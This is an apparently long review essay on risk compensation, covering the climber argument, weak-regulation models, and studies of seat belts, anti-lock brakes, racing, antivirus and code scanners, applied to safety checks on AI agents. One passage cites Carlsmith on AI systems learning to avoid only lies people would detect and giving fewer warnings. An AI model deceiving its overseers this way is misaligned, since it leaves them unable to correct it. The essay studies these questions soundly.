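Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for some chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death. They think AI safety work may be like the chalk, and they argue for this from four premises:

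1. **Certain failure:** AI will have a safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse:** The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect the outcome to be.
3. **Comparison:** The expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with safety work than without it.
4. **Common decency:** People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

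Cappelen and colleagues give an argument which concludes that people shouldn't do the safety work. They present it as a puzzle, since most readers will reject the conclusion but may struggle to say which premise is false. They don't object to safety measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, which doesn't make the instruments more dangerous later.

Unlike Trammell's, this argument doesn't require anyone to take more risk in response to the safety work. The climber would have kept climbing without the chalk, which only delays the fall until it is from higher up. Similarly, if AI becomes more powerful every year, anything that postpones the first failure makes that failure worse.

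#### Is failure certain?

Optimists reject the premise that safety measures are certain to fail, because they expect safety to improve faster than danger. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this expectation. Every safety mechanism depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a power switch. Near-perfect safety requires much more precision than causing damage does. And even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes get ahead, and the results would be worse the more powerful AI had become.

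These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't make a disaster with 10,000 deaths certain. The argument works only if its premise is very strong. If safety work cuts the chance of ever having such a disaster from 100% to 40% but doubles the damage if it happens, expected damage still falls by 20%. In a later paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne themselves analyse four "survival stories" about how humanity might avoid destruction by AI. In two of them, AI progress reaches a plateau.

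For ordinary agents, whether the premise holds depends on what counts as a failure. Hardly any e-mail agent will ever kill 10,000 people, but one will almost certainly delete the wrong file or send a message to the wrong customer at some point. Failures of this smaller kind will probably happen more than once, which casts doubt on the rest of the argument.

#### Does a worse first failure mean a worse outcome?

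Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing each year. A failure does one unit of damage in the first year, two in the second, and so on, because the agent keeps getting more powerful. On average, the first failure comes in year two and does two units of damage. A check that halves the failure rate delays the first failure to year four and raises its damage to four units, on average, so by the standard of the climber argument the check has made things worse.

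But the agent keeps running after it fails. Over twenty years, expected damage is 105 units without the check and 52.5 with it, even though the first failure is twice as bad with the check. The check would do no good only if it led the developer to make the stakes in every year twice what they would be without it, which is the usual break-even point for a check that blocks half the harm.

Cappelen and colleagues give an example with the same structure. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much bigger, but you should still save it. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but argue that AI may be different, because an early disaster might prevent later ones, and because AI that seems safe might attract more funding and make the final disaster come sooner.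 Both are possible, but these are claims about how people will respond to failures and to apparent safety, so they need their own evidence.

Some safety measures reduce the damage from a failure instead of postponing it. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such measures can keep up with very powerful AI. But in their climbing analogy, they concede that fixing handles to the rock could be a great idea, because the climber would get higher but could also grab a handle on the way down. A sandbox is like the handles, since it limits what an agent can damage whatever goes wrong inside it. A classifier that catches most bad commands is more like the climber's chalk, since it makes trouble rarer but doesn't limit the damage from a command that gets through.

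#### Do early failures teach anything?

A version of the climber argument seems plausible for ordinary agents, because developers learn from small failures. A developer whose agent deletes a test folder may revoke its permission to delete anything. If a check had blocked the deletion without alerting the developer, the agent might have kept that permission until it had access to something valuable.

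Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, prefers early warnings to late ones because weaker systems are easier to control and people have more time to respond. But he doesn't think warnings are enough. Penalising an AI system for lying may just teach it to avoid lies that people would detect. More capable systems may also produce fewer warnings whether or not they are safer, because they can better predict what people will notice. So learning from failure should work better for a system that makes careless mistakes, such as a careless e-mail agent, than for one that is deliberately hiding something.

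A check that blocks a harmful deletion and clearly reports it gives the developer the same information as the failure would have, without the damage. The concern that checks keep developers from learning from failures is therefore mainly a reason to avoid silent checks, and only a weak reason to go without checks.

#### Does safety work lead to more power?

The comparison premise is the closest to risk compensation. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warned that attempts to make AI safer can hasten its dangers, and recommended that researchers report how their work affects general capabilities as well as safety. Carlsmith describes one way this could happen. He expects people to find it increasingly hard to resist deploying systems that are useful and behave well in tests, even though those systems may behave badly once deployed.

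Some safety measures don't lead to more powerful AI. An online reader of Cappelen and colleagues objected that their argument overlooks pausing AI development, which would stop AI from becoming more powerful. Least privilege, which gives an agent only the permissions it needs, limits power more modestly. For example, taking away an agent's permission to send e-mail makes it both safer and less powerful.

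An agent also gains freedom only when a developer decides to grant it a new permission, whereas the climber goes up whatever the onlookers do. A check could make developers more or less likely to grant permissions, and logic alone can't settle which effect is more common.

Finally, a safety measure can be worth adopting even if it increases harm. Cappelen and colleagues accept that maintenance checklists may have contributed to larger aeroplanes and therefore deadlier crashes, but they think the benefits of air travel clearly outweigh this harm. A developer could likewise accept slightly more expected damage from an agent that does far more useful work, provided the people who would suffer the damage agree.

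### Weak rules that make a product less safe

A safety rule can also backfire when two companies contribute to the safety of one product. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a generalist, which builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use. The generalist first brings the technology to some level of safety, which the specialist can then raise. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue in proportions they agreed beforehand. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so if both are equally efficient, dividing the work equally is cheapest.

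If a regulator sets a minimum level of safety that only the specialist has to meet, the generalist can cut its own safety work, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference or give up the product. If the minimum is slightly below the level the companies would have reached without the rule, the product ends up less safe.

In a simple numerical example, revenue is split equally, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and the cost of adding safety is the square of the amount added.

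| Minimum safety | Safety from the generalist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the generalist, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With a minimum of 0.49, the generalist does no safety work and the specialist barely breaks even. A minimum of 0.40 reduces safety more, by a fifth. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the generalist would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall that far.

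Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum just below the unregulated level backfires whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire in this version of the model, where the companies invest only in safety. In their simulations where the companies also invest in performance, weak rules that applied only to the specialist still backfired in many cases.

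Regulating both companies solves the problem. Even a minimum of 0.25 for the generalist would prevent the loss of safety in the example. With the stricter pair of rules in the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. They would have liked to agree on this themselves, but without rules to hold them to it, each would have been tempted to do less than it promised.

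The generalist does less safety work because someone else has to do more, an effect called crowding out. Something similar could happen if a rule required companies that deploy agents to run a basic scanner, and the company supplying the underlying AI model then spent less on resistance to prompt injection. The result would be particularly bad if the scanner couldn't replace that work. In the theoretical model, a unit of safety is equally good whoever provides it, but a scanner that inspects code does little to stop a malicious e-mail.

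Competition might reduce the problem. The model has only one generalist, so a specialist left with almost no profit can't switch suppliers. A real agent developer could switch to a supplier that did more of the safety work, but only if it could identify one.

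## What studies of driving, sport and health found

Theory does not settle how much people compensate for added safety. Researchers have tried to measure this since the 1970s, mostly among drivers, and their estimates range from no offset to more than the whole safety gain. The better evidence suggests that compensation usually offsets part of the gain. Large offsets tend to occur where people can feel the added safety and have a use for it.

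### Peltzman and the American car safety rules

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety features that the United States had made compulsory in new cars in the 1960s, including seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and padded dashboards. He used figures from before the rules to forecast how many people would have died without them, then compared the forecast with actual deaths. He found that the rules had not reduced deaths, an offset of 100%. According to Econlib, an economics website, fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) sets out Peltzman's explanation that a safer car makes fast driving less risky, so people do more of it. This resembles Trammell's price-cut argument.

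The result depends heavily on the forecast of deaths without the rules. If that forecast was too low, rules that saved lives would seem to have had no effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the data to 1981 and allowed for other influences, such as the weight of cars and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel the lives saved in cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down*, found a substantial offset, though their estimate was imprecise.

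In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls his original calculation "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He still thinks drivers respond to safety rules, and says his critics dispute only how much they respond.

### Seat-belt laws

A seat belt protects the person wearing it but not pedestrians, so if belted drivers take more risks, deaths outside the car should rise. Some studies in Vrolix's review found such a rise. After Britain made belts compulsory in 1983, Harvey and Durbin (1986) estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They cautioned that something other than the law might explain the increases.

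William Evans and John Graham (1991) used data from all 50 American states and found that seat-belt laws cut deaths in cars by about 8%, roughly what engineers had predicted. But in states where police could fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for another offence, the laws were associated with 8.7% more pedestrian deaths and 14.3% more cyclist deaths.

Researchers who watched drivers directly saw no such change. Lund and Zador (1984) compared Newfoundland, where a law raised belt use from 16% to 77%, with Nova Scotia, which had no law. Following distances, turns in front of oncoming traffic and behaviour at amber lights changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that Newfoundland's drivers slowed down on expressways. Later economists reproduced the apparent harm to people outside cars, but it disappeared once they accounted for the possibility that dangerous conditions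 lead people to buckle up.

In *Traffic Safety and the Driver*, Leonard Evans put the offset from compulsory seat belts between −20% and 10%. A negative figure means drivers became more careful, perhaps because fastening a belt reminds them that they could crash.

### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer while braking hard. According to one forecast, they would prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes in Germany if every car had them.

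The strongest test was Aschenbrenner and Biehl's *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, which randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, so cautious drivers could not choose the safer cars. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, but the difference was small enough to be chance. According to Vrolix, drivers with anti-lock brakes also went faster, turned more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. In a further year of data, the two groups had similar accident rates overall, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

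Counting accidents probably exaggerates how much of the brakes' safety benefit was lost to risk compensation. Leonard Evans notes that the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were milder than the ones they prevented, so total harm may have fallen, though by less than engineers expected.

For *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, Sagberg, Fosser and Sætermo (1997) filmed 213 taxis on the road to Oslo airport and questioned the drivers when they arrived. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead at an average gap of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for the others. Anti-lock brakes don't shorten a driver's reaction time, so by leaving a smaller gap these drivers gave up some safety that the brakes could not restore. The study found no difference in speed, perhaps because the traffic was too dense for drivers to choose their own.

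NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, lent people instrumented cars for two months, one month with anti-lock brakes and one without, and found no significant change in speed, following distance or overtaking. However, the study used only six cars, and a month of ordinary driving may include few moments when the brakes make a noticeable difference, whereas a taxi driver has many more chances to learn what they can do.

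National crash statistics on anti-lock brakes are mixed. NHTSA found that the brakes reduced non-fatal crashes involving passenger cars by 6% and fatal collisions with pedestrians by 13%, but fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road increased by 9%. Faster driving or trouble using the brakes could explain that increase. TRL, a British transport research centre, found more accidents among women and older men in cars with anti-lock brakes, and suggested that younger men may be physically better able to use them.

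### Racing drivers

Risk compensation is easier to study in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, than on public roads because drivers have similar cars and the same compulsory equipment, and mostly race in dry weather. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit studied races from 1972 to 1993 and estimated that making cars 10% safer led to about 2% more reckless driving, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). Andrew Maness later analysed 662 races from 1994 to 2013 and put the increase at up to 3.8%, according to the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014). If "safer" means less harm per crash and crashes rise in proportion to recklessness, the extra recklessness cancelled about 18% of the safety gain in the first study and up to about 34% in the second.

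Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a rule that required drivers to wear a head and neck restraint. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, while the number of accidents per race rose, so the extra accidents offset little of the drivers' gain in safety. But the rule also increased the risk to spectators and pit crews, who had gained no protection. In Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), Sobel had called safer cars a "win-win situation" because fans enjoy crashes and injuries would fall, but this reasoning leaves out the risk to people beside the track.

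Formula One drivers seem to have compensated much more. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* reports that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, an offset of about 100%. This fits Trammell's suspicion that racing drivers compensate more than ordinary motorists, though the NASCAR estimates fit it less well.

### Helmets, bottle caps, vaccines and masks

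Scott and colleagues (2007) found that skiers and snowboarders who wore helmets were more cautious than those who did not. This is the opposite of what risk compensation predicts, but it doesn't rule out the effect, because cautious people may be more likely to buy helmets and might have been even more cautious without them.

An experiment with cyclists avoided this problem by having the same people ride with and without a helmet. Those who normally wore one rode more slowly without it. Those who normally didn't wear one rode at the same speed either way, so putting one on did not make them reckless. For motorcycle helmets, researchers disagree even about the direction of the effect. About half of the American states that had required them dropped the requirement after 1977, and deaths then rose by a larger percentage in the states that kept it. John Adams took this as a sign of compensation,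 but Renaud and Warkentin point out that other researchers reached the opposite conclusion from the same data.

Child-resistant caps can fail in a different way. They are hard to open, so some parents leave them off, and an open bottle is more dangerous than one closed with an ordinary cap. Viscusi (1984), who studied children's poisonings by aspirin and other painkillers, called this the "lulling effect". A driver with better brakes gains time by taking more risk, whereas these parents are avoiding a nuisance that the safety measure created. A developer who turns off a scanner because of its false alarms is doing much the same thing as these parents.

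In health, fears of risk compensation have sometimes gone beyond the evidence. Some people worried that the vaccine against HPV, the virus behind most cervical cancer, would make teenagers promiscuous. Health authorities rejected the argument, and many now offer the vaccine to children of 11 and 12. Renaud and Warkentin observe that the authorities could have decided otherwise, leaving many teenagers exposed to cancer because of an effect whose existence was still in question. Similar fears about circumcision have found little support either. Across 15 studies of men who have sex with men, circumcised men were no more likely to skip condoms or to have several partners. Aranguren and colleagues found that face masks did lead people to keep less distance from each other, but judged the compensation to be partial at best.

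### Driver-assistance systems

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep a set time gap behind the car ahead. Unlike a seat belt or a brake, it takes over part of the driver's job, so it is a closer parallel to software that reviews an AI agent's actions.

The studies in Vrolix's review disagree about whether adaptive cruise control makes people drive more aggressively. In a simulator, Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis (1998) found that drivers went faster, came closer to other cars and braked harder when they used it. Stanton and colleagues (1997) found no change in speed or following distance, but when the system failed, four of their twelve drivers hit the car in front. Rudin-Brown and Parker (2004) asked 18 drivers on a test track to respond whenever the brake lights of the car ahead came on. With the system running, the drivers responded within a safe time about a third less often.

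In the last two studies, the danger came from automation complacency, not bolder driving. A researcher who recorded only speed and distance would have concluded that Stanton's drivers were as safe as before. The equivalent mistake with agents would be to check whether developers had granted new permissions but not whether they still read what the agent did.

Evidence on newer systems arrives slowly. UDV, which researches accidents for German insurers, had to wait until enough cars had automatic emergency braking before it could compare their accidents with those of other cars. By 2023, up to 28% of German cars had such a system, but the share reached 54% among types such as luxury models and SUVs. A simple comparison would therefore also reflect differences between luxury and cheap cars, and between their drivers.

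### Hedlund's four conditions

Hedlund proposed four conditions for predicting when people will compensate. They have to notice the safety measure, it has to affect them, they need a reason to change their behaviour, and they need enough control to change it. If any of these was missing, he expected little or no compensation.

Some measures, such as side beams in car doors, fail the first condition. Few drivers know whether their car has these beams, so Leonard Evans expects almost no response to them. A measure can meet the second condition by making a task easier or by making people feel safer, and studded tyres do both. Rumar and colleagues (1976) secretly measured the speed of cars on a curve in Sweden and found that cars with studded tyres went faster but still had a larger margin before skidding than cars without them.

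Drivers can use up most of a safety benefit that they feel directly. Leonard Evans and Robert Herman (1976) had people decide when to cross in front of an oncoming car, and varied how fast the driver's own car accelerated. The faster setting gave drivers an extra half-second of safety, but they accepted gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up 74% of the extra time.

Motivation and control depend more on the situation. A taxi driver earns more by arriving sooner, and a racing driver may win by going faster. But a driver stuck in dense traffic, like the drivers outside Oslo, can't go faster however good the brakes are. Tight enforcement also takes away the driver's choice.

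These conditions suggest that people should respond more to measures that prevent accidents than to those that only make them less severe. Drivers feel better brakes every day, but an airbag does nothing until a crash. Sagberg and colleagues saw the shorter following distances in Oslo as support for this idea. Insurance data on airbags complicate it. Hoffer and Millner (1992) looked at 21 car models that gained a driver's airbag and found that injury claims rose relative to other cars for 16 of them, and collision claims rose for 18. In later data, injury claims rose in only two of four year-to-year comparisons.

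Results are worst when a measure meets all four conditions but provides little protection. Herms (1972) compared 400 painted pedestrian crossings with 400 unpainted ones over five years. Cars hit 177 people on the painted crossings and 31 on the unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but the risk per pedestrian was still about twice as high there. The paint seems to have made pedestrians feel safe without making drivers more careful.

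Developers of agents will often meet all four conditions. They can see the scanner's results, the scanner protects their own systems, giving the agent more freedom saves them work, and they set the agent's permissions themselves. A filter that a model's maker runs silently doesn't meet the first condition, so it should prompt much less compensation.

### Why compensation is hard to measure

People who choose protection differ from people who don't. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, tried to account for this by tracking 1,307 drivers in Washington State over five years. During that time, 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have these features, which makes them look more effective in a simple comparison and can hide compensation. After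 allowing for this, Winston and colleagues found that the features had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

The data do not fully support that conclusion. The study had no measurements of speed, and its original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. Early engineering estimates were that airbags would cut injuries by about 20%, or roughly three accidents in 16. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

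Accident counts can also be misleading because a safety device may change them without changing anyone's behaviour. In American data from the early 1990s, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead on wet roads but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. This pattern would appear even if nobody drove differently, because a car that stops more quickly gives the driver behind less time to react, especially if that driver has ordinary brakes. The pattern alone is therefore not evidence of risk compensation.

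An experiment can separate behaviour from mechanics, but researchers can't ethically expose people to serious danger. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) therefore had people install roof shingles in mixed reality, where a fall would do no harm. However, people may take risks in a simulation that they would never take on a real roof. Renaud and Warkentin report that Wilde himself dismissed simulator studies as a sham. Paying participants and fining them for accidents makes the risk more real, but only up to the amount a university can afford. In one driving simulator, a crash cost either 50 cents or two dollars. Experiments are also usually short and often use students, who may accept more risk than older people. When researchers ask people directly, they may not notice or admit that they have become less careful.

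Whether a study finds risk compensation can depend on which drivers it compares. Streff and Geller (1988) had people drive go-karts with or without a seat belt. People who first drove without a belt and then put one on drove faster with it. But when Streff and Geller compared separate groups, belted and unbelted drivers were equally fast. Renaud and Warkentin suggest that drivers responded to the change, which only those who had tried both could feel. A later Dutch experiment on real roads fits this explanation. According to ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, committed non-wearers who buckled up at a researcher's request drove faster, followed more closely and braked later. Vrolix adds that new wearers still showed signs of this in a follow-up study.

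For AI agents, this is another reason to observe the same developers before and after they get a scanner. Ideally, researchers would also observe a second group without a scanner, to account for other changes over the same period.

### Do people return to the same level of risk?

The Munich taxis are among the best evidence for risk homeostasis, Wilde's theory that people restore a target level of risk, because their accident rate hardly changed. Another common example is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. According to Building Speed, insurance claims fell by 40% but returned to normal after six weeks, and deaths were back at their earlier level after two years. Drivers apparently took great care while the roads felt dangerous and relaxed as they got used to them, which they could have done without having a fixed target level of risk.

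Laboratory support for risk homeostasis is ambiguous too. *Risk homeostasis theory*, by Hoyes and colleagues, reports that people overcompensated in some of their driving behaviour and treats this as support for the theory. But if people return to a target level of risk, as the theory says, they should stop when they reach it, so overcompensation is at best partial support.

The seat-belt laws are stronger evidence against the theory. Deaths in cars fell by about as much as engineers predicted, which would not have happened if drivers had restored their old level of risk. With the restraints in NASCAR, drivers had more accidents but far fewer serious injuries, which is also hard to reconcile with the theory.

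Renaud and Warkentin doubt that people have a stable target level of risk. Lion tamers and bomb-disposal experts grow used to dangers that would terrify most people, and a bad accident can change how much risk a person accepts. Renaud and Warkentin also conclude that no realistic and ethical experiment on computer users could isolate risk homeostasis. That conclusion need not apply to risk compensation in general. The Munich experiment showed that researchers can randomly assign a safety measure and observe how people respond, without knowing whether those people have a target level of risk.

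### How large the effect usually is

The estimates below use different measures of safety, so small differences between them mean little.

| Safety measure | Source of the estimate | Approximate offset |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory seat belts | Leonard Evans | −20% to 10% |
| Safer NASCAR cars, 1972–1993 | Sobel and Nesbit | 18% |
| Safer NASCAR cars, 1994–2013 | Maness | up to 34% |
| Faster acceleration at a junction | Evans and Herman | 74% |
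| Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis | Aschenbrenner and Biehl | about 100% of accidents, probably less of total harm |
| Formula One safety changes, 1963–1973 | *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* | about 100% |

An offset below one half is a reasonable first guess for measures that reduce the damage from an accident, such as seat belts or stronger cars. Offsets tend to be larger for measures that improve what the driver can do, such as better brakes or acceleration. The driver feels these improvements at once and can use them to go faster or save time. Formula One is an exception, perhaps because drivers who want to win have such a strong reason to use any safety they gain.

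By this reasoning, a sandbox that limits the damage an agent can do resembles a stronger car, unless the developer takes it as a reason to stop supervising. An automated reviewer that lets an agent work for hours without interruption is more like better brakes, because the developer notices the saved time every day. Most of these offsets also include only harm to the people the measure protected. Pedestrians and pit crews had no say in how much risk the drivers took, and customers whose data an agent handles usually have no say in how much risk the developer takes.

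## What studies of security software and code scanners found

Antivirus programs and code scanners are more like automated checks on AI agents than seat belts are, because they also inspect software and miss some of the dangers. But studies of how people behave around them are scarcer and mostly weaker than the road-safety studies. Some measure whether people take more risk, such as by visiting unsafe websites, while others measure whether people pay less attention, such as by checking for intruders less often as an administrator. In code review, the clearest effect is that developers shift their attention to the lines a tool has commented on, which isn't the same as being careless.

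### Antivirus software

Jardine (2020), in *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software*, surveyed 1,072 people and found that users of commercial antivirus software were more likely than non-users to report a security incident in the past year. Jardine explains this with a revised version of Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, in which a new security product can make people less safe at first and makes little or no difference in the long run. Consistent with this theory, the association weakened by about 7 percentage points per year of use, and after five years Jardine could no longer distinguish users from non-users.

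Another result suggests how this might happen. People without antivirus software who considered certain e-mail habits risky reported somewhat fewer incidents, presumably because they avoided those habits. Among antivirus users, seeing the habits as risky was not linked to fewer incidents, perhaps because they relied on the software to protect them.

But self-reports can't show whether the software or the incident came first. Many people probably buy antivirus software because of an infection. Someone who did so last month will report that infection as an incident in the past year, while someone who did so five years ago won't. This alone would make the gap shrink with years of use, even if nobody took more risk.

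Antivirus software also alerts people to malware they would otherwise never notice. Suppose malware reaches 20 of 100 users and 20 of 100 non-users. The software blocks 15 of the attacks on users and displays an alert each time, while non-users notice only 5 of their 20 infections. In a survey, users would then report 15 incidents and non-users 5, even though the software had prevented three quarters of the infections among users.

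Jardine corrected for both possibilities and still found a gap. But these corrections depend on how well a survey captures people's reasons for buying the software and what they know about their own computers. Even if the software did cause the extra incidents, the counts don't show what users did differently.

*Risk Compensation in Home-User Computer Security Behavior*, by Pearman, Kumar and colleagues, came closer to observing behaviour by monitoring the computers of more than 200 Windows users for over a year. It also surveyed 114 of these users and 135 online workers. People with antivirus software were more likely to have turned off system updates, and more likely to say that they delayed or declined updates, but neither difference was statistically significant. The only significant difference was that antivirus users were more likely to have had viruses in the past, which could be why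 they installed the software. The findings were preliminary, and the samples may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

Some participants explained why they had the software. One worked online and had to visit many websites that they didn't fully trust. Another liked to "poke around on the Internet" and wanted something to clean up the results. Pearman and colleagues thought these answers implied risk compensation. The second answer may well be an example, but the first participant probably had to visit those websites anyway, in which case the software made a risky job safer.

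People who were more engaged in maintaining their computers also did not necessarily have more secure machines, according to a research summary on CPS-VO, a website for security researchers. Studies of risk compensation should therefore measure both the behaviour and the resulting harm where possible.

In an experiment on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, researchers offered between one cent and one dollar to anyone who would download an unknown program and run it for an hour. The program was harmless, but it sent the researchers a list of everything else running on the computer. Of the 766 people with security software, 17.6% also had malware, compared with 11.6% of the 199 people without security software. The researchers suggested that people with security software might trust it too much and behave more riskily.

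This comparison doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it has other problems. The researchers identified programs only by name, and they thought some of the "security software" was probably malware in disguise. Computers infected with fake antivirus programs would then count as protected, which could produce the association by itself. Everyone in the sample had also just agreed to run a stranger's program, so they weren't typical computer users.

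The same experiment produced a clearer case of false assurance. On forums where Mechanical Turk workers rate tasks, people considered this one legitimate, partly because their antivirus programs hadn't flagged the program. Antivirus programs generally look for known malware, so the lack of an alert about a new program is weak evidence that it is safe. It's unclear whether anyone who ran the program would have refused without this reassurance.

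### Monitoring for intruders

A laboratory experiment tested whether better security makes defenders less watchful. Participants decided how often to check a computer system for intrusions, which occurred at random. Each check had a cost, as did every moment an intrusion went undetected. Participants could also buy additional security. When security increased, they monitored less well. This effect was statistically significant but only partly offset the benefit of the added security.

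This study is better evidence than the antivirus surveys because the researchers knew when intrusions happened and could observe every check. Participants chose whether to buy the security, but the researchers expected this to make the effect look smaller, since people who choose protection tend to be more cautious.

Some of this relaxation could be sensible. Let *α* be the average time between intrusions, *C*₁ the cost of a check and *C*₂ the cost of each unit of time that an intrusion goes undetected. A defender who checks at intervals of *x* will discover an intrusion after about *x*/2 on average. The total cost per unit of time is therefore roughly

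*C*₁/*x* + *C*₂*x*/(2*α*).

This is lowest when

*x* = √(2*αC*₁/*C*₂).

The researchers chose the costs so that the best interval between checks equalled the average time between intrusions, which makes the right answer easy to guess. If intrusions occur every 30 seconds on average, for example, the best plan is to check every 30 seconds.

If better security makes intrusions half as frequent, *α* doubles and the best interval between checks grows by a factor of √2, from 30 seconds to about 42. The total time that intrusions go undetected would fall by 50% if the defender kept checking every 30 seconds, but it falls by only about 29% with checks every 42 seconds. A defender who calculated perfectly would therefore offset about 41% of the improvement in exchange for fewer checks. To show that people have become complacent, an experiment has to compare their behaviour with this new optimum,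 not just with what they did before.

The participants also changed how they monitored in response to recent intrusions, although the intrusions were random and a recent one did not help predict the next. Developers could make the same mistake with an agent's log by reading it closely after a bad day and neglecting it after a quiet week. But an incident with an agent may reveal a previously unknown weakness, which is a good reason to check the log more often.

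### Cyber insurance

A large experiment found no sign that insurance against cyberattacks leads to moral hazard, in which people become careless because the insurer pays for part of the damage.

In the experiment described in *The human factor in cybersecurity* (Gómez González, 2021), 4,800 participants from Germany, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom each received virtual money that they could later exchange for cash. They learned that a cyberattack might cost them some of their earnings. They could buy advanced protection, which halved the chance of an attack, and a basic or premium insurance policy, which would repay part of the loss.

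They then registered for a conference on a mock website, knowing that careless behaviour would make an attack more likely. The experiment scored their behaviour from 0 (safest) to 1 (riskiest). Weak passwords contributed up to 0.4 and giving away optional personal details up to 0.3. Not opening the privacy policy and not logging out each added 0.15.

| What participants bought | Average risk score |
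|---|---|
| Basic protection (free) | 0.674 |
| Advanced protection | 0.638 |
| No insurance | 0.645 |
| Basic insurance | 0.649 |
| Premium insurance | 0.640 |

The small differences between the insurance groups were not statistically significant. People with advanced protection behaved slightly more safely than people with basic protection, a statistically significant difference. Advanced protection is more like a safety check on an AI agent than insurance is, because it reduces the chance of harm instead of only compensating for it.

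Participants chose what to buy, so these results have the same weakness as the study of skiers' helmets. Of the participants who bought premium insurance, 91% also bought advanced protection, compared with 51% of those who bought no insurance. Cautious people evidently bought more of both, which could have hidden any moral hazard.

The experiment could have avoided this problem because it assigned policy prices at random. Comparing the behaviour of people who faced different prices would have separated the effect of insurance from the caution of those who bought it. But the price differences changed the purchase rate for premium insurance by at most about six percentage points, so the comparison could have detected only a large effect.

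In *Cyberinsurance adoption strategies and security of online behaviour*, Gómez, Branley-Bell and colleagues (2025) conclude that insured people "maintain or enhance their security practices". The scores are compatible with "maintain", but they don't show that insurance made anyone more careful. The experiment also covered only one short registration, so insured people who chose equally good passwords then might still become careless over the following year.

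Gómez González also estimated each participant's attitude to risk from a series of lotteries, and used it to work out which combination of protection and insurance would suit them best. Only 5.3% bought that combination, or 8.0% when better protection made the insurance cheaper. People tended to buy too much safety. This is a reason for caution about models such as Trammell's, which assume that a lab maximises its expected payoff, because many people don't choose that way, at least when the stakes are small.

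### What developers believe about code scanners

No study appears to have measured whether developers ship riskier software because they have a scanner. Existing research covers what developers believe about scanners, how they set them up and how they review code with automated help, any of which could affect the safety of the software they release.

*False negative* (Ami, Moran and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 practitioners about static security scanners. The participants worked on products ranging from car sensors to financial software. They didn't expect any scanner to find every kind of flaw, but they believed that a scanner finds, or should find, all the flaws it claims to cover. One participant, when asked whether this was based on belief or evidence, said it was belief. The participant assumed the scanner was reliable because it had good user ratings and many developers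 used it.

This confidence wasn't justified. An earlier evaluation of well-regarded scanners that look for mistakes in cryptographic code had found serious, previously unknown flaws that made them miss problems they were supposed to detect. Few participants would have discovered such flaws, because they had chosen their scanners for reasons such as reputation, price, convenience or pressure from management. Only one had systematically compared scanners, starting with a list of 10 to 15 and testing the best four on examples designed for the company's own needs. The others either didn't know of any public benchmarks or thought they were too basic or biased towards particular products.

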